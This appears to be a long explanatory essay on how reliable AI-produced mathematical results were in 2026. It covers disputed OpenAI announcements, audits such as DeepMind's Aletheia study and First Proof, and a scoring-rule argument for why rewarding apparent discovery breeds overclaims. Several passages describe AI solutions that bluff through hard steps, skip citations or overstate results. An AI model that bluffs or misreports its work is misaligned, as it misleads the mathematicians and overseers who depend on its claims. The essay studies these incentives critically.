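The other result concerns groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. Astra's proof shows that at least one group isn't. The discovery stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he and some colleagues traced the key step to ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the later paper, nevertheless called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

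The problems were with novelty and credit; neither critic disputed that the theorems were true. Readers would take OpenAI's "no progress" to mean that the experts were stuck, and the 2019 paper is good evidence that they weren't. OpenAI might defend its sentence on a narrow reading, because a paper can supply a crucial idea without improving the main result.

The critics disagreed about blame. Miller alleged a deliberate and systematic disregard for earlier work that amounted to research misconduct. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and he blamed a "big PR machine" that wants to sound impressive. We can't tell from a missing citation whether anyone left it out on purpose. But the claim that progress had stalled for a decade came from the press release, not the paper, which fits Fournier-Facio's explanation. OpenAI changed the wording,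 said it took responsibility for the correctness of the results, and promised small updates to the paper.

Another 2026 claim, an AI-generated refutation of Connes's rigidity conjecture, is still disputed. Mathematicians can build a certain infinite-dimensional algebra from any group, and Alain Connes conjectured that different groups within one special class always give different algebras. A refutation must produce two groups from the class and prove that they differ but have the same algebra.

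### The withdrawals from the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model had produced the manuscripts after the company posed roughly 4,000 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, and two of those depended on the third.

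Infobae (2026) also reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting some of the claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, wasn't surprised that one error had spread across several manuscripts. If a model builds new results on its own earlier ones, a mistake in an earlier result carries over to everything that depends on it.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, about 0.4%, within a day. That figure doesn't measure the error rate, because hardly anybody could have read the rest by then. OpenAI had warned that the results were at different stages of checking and that those without a Lean version might contain errors. The warning makes the release less of an overclaim than if it had presented all 722 as established theorems. Townsend thought the company should have published the Lean-checked manuscripts first.

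The manuscripts' importance was also in doubt. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one had been formally verified. Even OpenAI's guide to the collection ran to about 40 pages.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The most famous claim had come a month earlier. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For a fluid that can't be compressed they are

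$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\,\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, while the term (u·∇)u lets the motion feed on itself. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly must remain smooth or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

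In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official description allows four answers. In statements A and B, smooth flows last forever, and in C and D, which allow an outside force, they can break down.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a fluid that starts at rest can form a vortex that spirals inward, growing longer and thinner, until its speed becomes infinite while its total energy stays finite. Given any incompressible flow, one can solve the first equation for the force f that would produce it. Keeping that force smooth while the velocity blows up is hard because enormous terms must cancel almost exactly.

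OpenAI described the process in more detail than most such announcements do. It had assigned all the open Millennium problems to groups of AI agents running an unreleased model. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the group that succeeded. They reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours producing and checking a Lean version. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

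The result answers the question as Clay set it, but leaves open whether a blowup can happen without an outside force. OpenAI plainly stated that the result involves such a force, so it did not overclaim. Some headlines did overstate OpenAI's results. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* is about a later OpenAI result on another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. The article itself explains that OpenAI's model proved only the first half of that problem and that the second half remains untouched.

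### What the checks of the Navier–Stokes proof have covered

Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's evaluation "deliberately unhurried". The institute's rules normally require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted before the institute considers a prize.

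NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but struggled to learn from its 166 dense pages. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. A true theorem can matter less than expected if nobody understands why it is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its problems partly in the hope that solving them would require new ideas that others could use.

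Much of the confidence in the proof comes from its Lean version, which differs from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain the danger with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was still wrong.

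They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. One lemma concerns a function F and the function N⁻¹F that one gets by undoing a particular derivative of it. The paper and the code bound the size of N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives as follows:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

Here C and K are constants that depend on m, and the number attached to each norm is the order of the highest derivative it includes. The Lean bound is weaker because it uses five extra derivatives of F where the paper's uses four. This difference arises because the two proofs sum different infinite series. The paper and the code also use different arguments to bound the effect of pressure, and the resulting bounds differ.

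Bastounis and colleagues show that a reader can't rely on Lean to verify each step of the paper. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and losing one derivative in a lemma may not affect the final theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

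The main theorem is probably true, but the paper that people are trying to learn from still needs ordinary refereeing. *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, a UA.News summary of BBC reporting from around the start of December, describes the result as not yet verified as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming that a blowup also occurs in the version without an outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that they had not released a file of numerical data needed for one key step. Nobody else can fully check the claim until they release it.

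### Who deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also central to the dispute over OpenAI's result. They had worked for about a year on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026), they obtained a blowup with a smooth outside force on 15 August and checked it in Lean a week later. Buckmaster credits earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa for the approach.

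The pair had used AI tools throughout, including OpenAI's programming assistant Codex, into which they put their drafts. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster's account of his talks with OpenAI. Buckmaster says he asked when the company had sent its first prompt and eventually learned that it had done so within the previous few days, after information about his work had reached OpenAI. He also asked whether the model had been trained on his Codex sessions. The company told him the model did not look up user data, and he says he got no answer when he asked again about training.

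OpenAI agrees that rumours prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and realised only later that the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the company denied all the allegations.

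The company first wrote that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Hindustan Times, it later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. Outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had also used an outside force, because he knew of nobody else taking that route. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because two of Clay's four official statements allow a force and OpenAI says it gave all four to its agents. Any systematic attempt at the prize would have included that route. OpenAI's own Euler result also has no outside force. The rumour may still have helped OpenAI, because anyone who hears that a famous problem has just been solved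 learns that an intense effort is now likely to succeed, even without seeing the proof.

Dividing the credit between the agents and the people at OpenAI is just as awkward. The staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result looked promising, and had Codex pass the most useful ideas from one group to another. OpenAI says the ideas themselves came from the agents. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI, while the article's summary credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI".

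### The unit-distance and Jacobian results

Two earlier claims from 2026 have been much less controversial. Smithsonian Magazine mentions both as cases where AI had already helped to solve a famous problem. An internal OpenAI model found what the magazine calls a clever solution to a problem that Erdős posed in 1946, and Alpöge used one of Anthropic's models to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

Erdős's problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs. Erdős arranged points in a grid to get slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better when n is large. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows without limit, so no single set of points can prove or refute it. Either answer needs an argument that covers infinitely many values of n, which somebody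 has to read or formalise.

The Jacobian conjecture is different. It concerns maps that take a list of numbers to another list of the same length by means of polynomials, for example

$$F(x, y) = (x + y^2,\; y).$$

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. For this F it equals 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes F. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it.

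A counterexample is a list of polynomials, and checking it takes two steps. A computer algebra program first multiplies out the determinant and confirms that every variable cancels. One then needs two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse. Every counterexample over the complex numbers has such a pair, because an older theorem shows that a polynomial map that never sends two points to the same place has a polynomial inverse. If the polynomials are short, a student can finish the check in an afternoon.

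This leaves little room for overclaiming. Correctness doesn't depend on anyone's reputation or on the elegance of the write-up. The question was already precise and considered important by mathematicians, so nobody can exaggerate either afterwards. The conjecture is so famous that an older published counterexample would almost certainly have been noticed. Claims about scope still need care, because a counterexample in three variables extends to four or more, by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged, but doesn't settle the case of two. Readers also have to trust the account of how much the model contributed, since checking the polynomials doesn't reveal who found them.

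Alpöge's later proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, was extremely long. On 20 November he posted a four-page note, which began "I believe I have", together with 17 million lines of Lean code. Nobody can read that much code, but people can read the few lines at the top that state the theorem. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

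James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who had found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof hard to learn from, said he was 98 or 99% confident, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge admitted that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". This doesn't weaken the proof, and it is unusually frank for such a big announcement.

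### Which cases come to light

The errors described above are only the ones somebody caught, so they are a misleading guide to how common such errors are. Sakana published its kernels, so other people could run them and find the flaw within days. OpenAI's five-member outside committee on Yang–Mills said on 10 November that it was satisfied after comparing the Lean code with the problem, but the 1,147-page written proof was still secret when Mint reported this, so outside readers could not check it for mistakes.

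Suppose two companies each announce 100 results, 20 of them false. The first publishes its code and data, and outsiders catch 15 of the errors. The second posts only summaries, and outsiders catch two. Because it was more open, the first company will seem more than seven times as unreliable as the second, although equal shares of their results were false.

Fame also skews this set of cases, because hundreds of experts will look at a claim about a Millennium problem, while a modest claim about an obscure problem may never be read. OpenAI appears in most of the mathematical cases here, but it also made many of the announcements. Comparing its reliability with another company's would require a list of each company's attempts, made before anyone knew which had succeeded.

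## Audits that count failures as well as successes

The cases described so far can't show how often AI claims fail without a count of all the claims made. Readers need to know how many announcements a company made to judge how far to trust them, and how many problems its system tried, including the ones it failed, to judge how good the system is. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced AI solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They draw on a 2026 lecture by Terence Tao, who complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" and that companies often also leave out the costs and the amount of human guidance.

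OpenAI reported ten math results from its Astra model in August 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but the company didn't disclose how many. A few studies do report the outcome of every problem on a list.

### Aletheia's 700 problems

The most detailed of these audits is Google DeepMind's study of its mathematics agent, Aletheia. The agent uses a language model as a generator that writes a solution, a verifier that looks for flaws in it, and a reviser that tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset number of attempts. In December 2025 the team ran Aletheia for a week on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open, and got back 212 answers marked as potentially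 correct.

Mathematicians then read all 212 answers. Most of them weren't specialists in the relevant fields, so they began with a quick, rough sort, which left 27 candidates for specialists to examine closely. The mathematicians marked 12 answers as ambiguous, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

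The number of solutions that seemed new had fallen from nine to five by the time the study first appeared. In the revised version of 5 February 2026, Feng and colleagues count four of the 13 solutions as new and the other nine as already in the literature. Aletheia had pointed to the published solution in five of those nine cases, and in the other four it had worked out an answer before people found a published one.

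A company in a hurry could have stopped at any stage and written a headline:

| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by Aletheia's verifier | 212 | 30% | "AI solves 212 open Erdős problems" |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% | "Mathematicians confirm 63 AI solutions" |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | "AI settles 13 problems listed as open" |
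| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% | "AI makes new progress on four Erdős problems" |

The first headline would have been false for most of the problems it counted. The second and third would have been literally true but very misleading. Even the fourth needs careful reading, because two of the four solutions settle only part of a problem and another follows immediately from published results. The remaining solution is to problem 1051, which the team tentatively describes as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest.

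Problem 1051 also shows that experts can disagree about correctness. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's original answer accepted it. The fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They couldn't resolve the disagreement, so the paper uses an answer from a different run of the agent.

The percentages in the table are also limited because nobody graded the discarded attempts at the 488 problems for which the verifier approved nothing, and some of them may have been correct. The study is therefore much better evidence about the answers Aletheia put forward than about everything it could have solved.

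### Why novelty took longer to check than correctness

Checking a proof ends at its last line, but a search for an earlier proof has no definite end, because finding nothing may only mean that one looked in the wrong place. The answer to problem 1089, for instance, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that they had resolved an Erdős problem. Finding such a remark requires knowing the field well enough to guess which papers might contain the result under another description.

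DeepMind's count of new solutions fell only because of what was found in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

The researchers also searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied the four rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones. This can't rule out "subconscious plagiarism", their term for reproducing an argument absorbed in training, because the logs show only what the model looked up and wrote while working on a problem, not which training documents made it likely to produce a particular idea.

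The broadest tally of AI work on these problems, a wiki that Tao created for the community, has the same difficulty. Up to 30 June 2026 it listed 57 problems as standalone AI solutions, and 24 for which people had later found comparable results in the literature. Neither figure is a success rate, because people add results when they have something to report and nobody records the failed attempts. The 57 may also fall, since people have had the least time to find earlier results that match the newest entries.

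### Conjectures drawn at random

Erdős problems are an unusual sample, because so many people have tried AI systems on them. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, one per paper. They gave the conjectures to three GPT models in turn, from weakest to strongest, with each later model attempting only those still unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Each answer was then reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that had produced it, and 84% of the 125 answers passed.

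Jenne and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a success rate. A reviewer that is a copy of the solver may miss the same errors. Aletheia's verifier had approved all 137 answers that mathematicians later found flawed.

Many of the counterexamples also seemed to rest on misreadings of the conjectures. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a network with a single point and no connections. Missing definitions could explain such misreadings in the Aletheia study. That explanation is weaker here, because the first model received the whole paper and an instruction to interpret the conjecture "in the spirit that the authors intended", though mathematicians often leave out assumptions that everyone in their subfield knows.

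The models' answers often disclosed this. Some had a paragraph headed "Scope" explaining that the counterexample refuted the conjecture exactly as stated and suggesting how to amend it. Anyone who cut that paragraph and announced a refutation would overclaim, even though the model's answer did not.

Answers that the models themselves labelled unresolved typically contained five to eight statements with proofs, and Jenne and colleagues write that these answers gave the impression of having almost reached a resolution. In one case, however, the third model reported that a central inequality in the second attempt was false. Neither the length of an attempt nor the number of proved statements predicted whether the next model would succeed, so a judge who rewarded visible progress on these problems would have been rewarding something with no apparent connection to solving them.

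### First Proof

The First Proof project uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but haven't yet published, so each question has a known answer that a model can't find online. For the first round, in February 2026, the organisers posted ten questions with encrypted answers and gave the public a week to try them. *First Proof* (2026) cautions that ten questions are too few for a benchmark.

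OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI said in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had initially thought its attempt at problem 2 was also likely to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. No referees formally graded this round, so there is no official verdict on any of the attempts.

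Even if all five proofs are right, the model didn't solve half the problems by itself in one try. OpenAI was still training it during the week, and staff sometimes suggested retrying an approach that had looked promising. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI disclosed all of this and admitted that the process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

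For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves to be sure no human helped. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe how 30 specialists graded 39 solutions from four systems without knowing which system had written each one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. That figure combines the results of all four systems, so any one system may have solved fewer.

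A pass meant the solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told the referees not to mark a correct and comprehensible solution below that level, however bad its citations. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, the mathematician who had contributed the problem. Several of the solutions used his terminology and even the same letters as labels, which made the source clear, but did not cite his paper. The organisers write that a human who submitted such work would have been flagged for plagiarism.

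The referees also noticed repeatedly that the AI solutions explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". The training explanation predicts this, because a grader who can't follow the hard step may still be impressed by the careful pages around it. But the pattern could also come from a simple lack of ability, since a student who can do only the easy parts of a problem will hand in much the same thing.

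The third round, whose results came out on 14 October 2026, changed the scoring. Referees could give an incorrect solution a negative score, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero. Jiang and colleagues report that ProofCouncil passed nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none.

The new scoring makes bluffing costly. Suppose a correct proof scores 1 and a wrong one −1, which are the ends of the scale the referees used. A system with probability p of being right can expect

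$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

from submitting, so it should leave the page blank if p is below one half. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that Siege, which is built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit anything for five of the ten problems. It therefore passed three of the five it did submit. A table that lists only passes treats its five refusals as if they were five wrong proofs, although a wrong proof wastes a referee's day and a refusal doesn't.

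Jiang and colleagues advise against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, since both the problems and the grading changed.

### FrontierMath Erdős

Bloom had criticised people for treating his website as a benchmark, because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In August 2026 he helped Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, build a better one. He chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult from a list of 652 open problems. His minimum standard was that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Choosing the problems beforehand prevents anyone from exaggerating their importance after a model has solved them.

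Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time, no internet connection and no human help. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

Astra nearly had a third. In the same run, it disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testers' software calculated the cost at an older model's rate, about half the true price. At the real rate the disproof cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

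They made further attempts with larger budgets and reported them separately. Across all attempts, Astra resolved five of the conjectures at least once. All 172 completed attempts at 56 of the others failed.

The cost per solution depends heavily on whether failed attempts are counted. Astra's two official solutions cost $218 and $247, so a press release could truthfully have said that it solves important open problems for less than $250 each. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution once the failed attempts are included. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total for all attempts, official and unofficial, at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures. The $2,000 that OpenAI quoted for its ten August results is hard to interpret without the same information about failed attempts.

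The score of two out of 68 soon stopped being a good guide to what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page updated on 29 October, lists 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release earlier that month. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first allows one attempt at $300 and the second counts anyone's success at any price. Still, the newer figure is strong evidence that the October release contained important results, because an outsider had named these problems as important beforehand and Epoch AI links to Lean proofs for solutions from the release.

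### The denominator of the October 2026 release

OpenAI disclosed more about its attempts in October than in August. It said the 372 groups of results came from about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results followed one fixed procedure. This leaves less room for hidden human steering than in the first round of First Proof.

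Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but the model's actual success rate could be higher or lower. One group can contain several proofs of a result or several consequences of it, so groups and problems don't match one to one. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so correct solutions to minor problems may be missing. That would make 9% too low. Some of the published proofs may also be wrong, like the three that OpenAI withdrew the next day, and that would make 9% too high.

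DeepMind published how many of Aletheia's answers failed at each stage. OpenAI published only the first and last numbers for a similar process. To compare the two, a reader would need to know how many of the 4,000 problems had a claimed solution from the model, and how many of those solutions OpenAI's staff rejected because the proof was wrong, the problem was misread or the result was already known.

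Outsiders could still estimate the error rate of what OpenAI published. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Suppose mathematicians drew 50 of the remaining results at random, checked them thoroughly and found no errors. If 6% of the results were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be

$$0.94^{50} \approx 4.5\%,$$

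so they could be fairly confident that the true error rate was lower than that. The random draw is essential, because otherwise experts will read the famous results and leave the rest alone.

### What a proof assistant settles

A submission can pass Lean's checks without proving the intended theorem if it assumes the conclusion, proves a similar-looking theorem instead, or redefines a word in the statement so that the theorem becomes trivial. For FrontierMath Erdős, the testers used a program called Comparator that blocks all of these. It accepts a submission only if the theorem and every definition behind it match the testers' own copy and the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Lean's core then rechecks the whole proof. Barring a bug in this software, a proof that passes is correct.

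The encoded statement may still differ from the question people care about. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing library. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom then reviewed them. Epoch AI acknowledged that errors might remain and looked for more expert reviewers.

In an earlier study that Adamczewski and Bloom discuss, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-writing agent on 353 formal statements taken from Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. Those nine statements came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. Whether a fifth was solved depends on which of several meanings of "density" Erdős had in mind. The other two remain open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other.

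When OpenAI released its August results with Lean proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to judge whether the result matters, even when the statement is right.

A missing Lean proof, however, is poor evidence that a result is false. The written proof that refuted Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is 18 pages, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof depends on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A model in FrontierMath Erdős could find a correct argument but spend its $300 budget before it finished translating the argument into Lean. The scores therefore probably understate how much mathematics the models can do.

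### Why a high failure rate doesn't reveal its cause

Mathematicians rejected more than two-thirds of the Aletheia answers they could grade. Feng and colleagues mention that training may have taught the model to bluff, but the same agent did far better on easier material. It returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and those solutions scored 98.3%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct.

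The difficulty of the problems could explain most of this by itself. Let s be the share of problems the system solves correctly and e the share of wrong solutions that its verifier approves by mistake. If the verifier never rejects a correct solution, the share of approved answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-s)\,e}{s + (1-s)\,e}.$$

Suppose the verifier misses one wrong solution in five (e = 0.2). If the system solves 90% of the problems, about 2% of the approved answers are wrong. If it solves 9%, as Aletheia did when technically correct answers are counted, 67% are wrong. These figures are close to what DeepMind found at the two extremes, even though the example assumes the same verifier error rate in both cases and no increase in bluffing. The real verifier may well have been worse on research problems, and DeepMind didn't use exactly the same model throughout, but a high failure rate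 alone isn't evidence of either.

If rewarding apparent insight leads to overclaims, one prediction is that claims should fail most often in ways that no machine checks for. The audits agree with this prediction. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 missed the intended question, and nine of the other 13 weren't new. But the agreement is partly automatic, because once graders have removed the incorrect proofs, any remaining failures must be of some other kind.

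None of these audits compared models that differ only in their rewards, so they can't show that rewards cause the failures. FrontierMath Erdős compares five models on the same problems, but the models come from two companies and differ in much more than their rewards. The audits also grade what a model answers when asked to attempt a problem rather than what a company announces, and DeepMind, for example, never announced 212 solutions.

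## Why rewarding the signs of discovery should produce overclaims: the theoretical argument

One can work out what a reward ought to encourage without running an experiment. The usual method is to imagine a claimant that settles on whatever behavior earns the highest average score, and ask when it would claim a discovery. The claimant could be a language model in training, a student or a company. It doesn't need to understand the scoring or want to mislead anyone, as long as its higher-scoring habits become more common over time.

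### When a wrong claim costs nothing

Suppose that a system's best answer to a question has probability p of being right. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer, and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". The average score from answering is then

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p,$$

so answering beats "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, even if the chance of being right is one in a million.

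*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain why language models still make things up after training meant to stop it. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions may still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer that contains fabrications. Benchmarks don't train models directly, but developers choose training data and methods partly by benchmark scores. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) finds the same flaw in the usual verifiable reward, which gives a lucky guess the same reward as real knowledge and gives "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer.

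The obvious remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1, the average score from answering becomes

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The average score is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the claimant should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points and the average score is 10(p − 0.9). A system that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 80% sure loses one point. The third round of First Proof had a penalty of 1, which set the threshold at one half.

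Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the main AI benchmarks to do the same and to state the penalty in each question, because how confident a system should be before answering depends on the size of the penalty.

A later paper by the same team, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows how much the scoring rule can matter. The researchers had GPT-5 answer 4,326 factual questions. They then had it answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This simple precaution reduced right answers from 49% to 42% and wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would score the model lower with this precaution. If each error loses one point, the average score rises from 0.05 to 0.28.

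The threshold applies separately to each part of a breakthrough claim. Suppose that a system is 95% sure its proof is correct, 90% sure it has understood the question and 70% sure the result is new. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is

$$0.95\times 0.90\times 0.70\approx 60\%.$$

With t = 0.9, the system should state that the proof is correct but shouldn't announce a discovery. A scoring rule without penalties would favour announcing everything.

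### Errors that need no incentive

The calculation assumes that the claimant can accurately estimate its own chance of being right, and current models often can't. The same paper tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the factual questions after telling them how the scoring worked. When the stakes were equivalent to losing 3 or 9 points per error, all four still answered so often that they scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Earlier training may have made them overconfident, or they may be bad at estimating whether their answers are right.

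Kalai and colleagues also show that pretraining produces some errors even without any reward for guessing. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it has to learn each one from text, and many birthdays appear there only once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least 20% of such facts wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Whether a problem has an old solution is often a fact of this kind. Pommerenke settled Erdős problem 1043 in an aside that even the review of his paper didn't mention, so a model could easily treat the problem as open without any training that rewards overclaiming. This half of the theory supports the plain-error explanation.

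OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the theory, argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), written as a rebuttal, argues that no change of incentives can cure hallucination, because the architecture of current language models forces them to fill gaps in their data with something plausible. It says incentives can at best constrain the output. The dispute matters less for overclaims than for hallucination in general, because an overclaim is an output. A penalty that stops a system from announcing a doubtful proof prevents the overclaim, even if the system made mistakes while producing the proof.

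The mathematics fits discoveries less well than it fits facts such as birthdays. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, treats statements as true only if the source documents contain them. A correct theorem that nobody had written down before would count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this by letting a statement be valid without appearing in the training text. But its scoring still relies on a grader who can tell right answers from wrong ones, and an open problem has no known answer to grade against.

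### A judge who can't always tell

Without an answer key, a person or an LLM judge has to decide which results look like discoveries. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 candidate results, of which 50 are sound and new, and approves 40 of those (80%) and 95 of the other 950 (10%). The judge is fairly good, since a real discovery is eight times as likely to be approved as any other candidate. But about 70% of the approved results aren't discoveries, because there were so many more bad candidates than good ones.

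Now suppose that developers train the system on the judge's approvals, and that it learns to write more persuasively but makes no more discoveries. The judge now approves 20% of the bad candidates, so total approvals rise from 135 to 230. The table compares this system with one that writes as before but makes twice as many discoveries.

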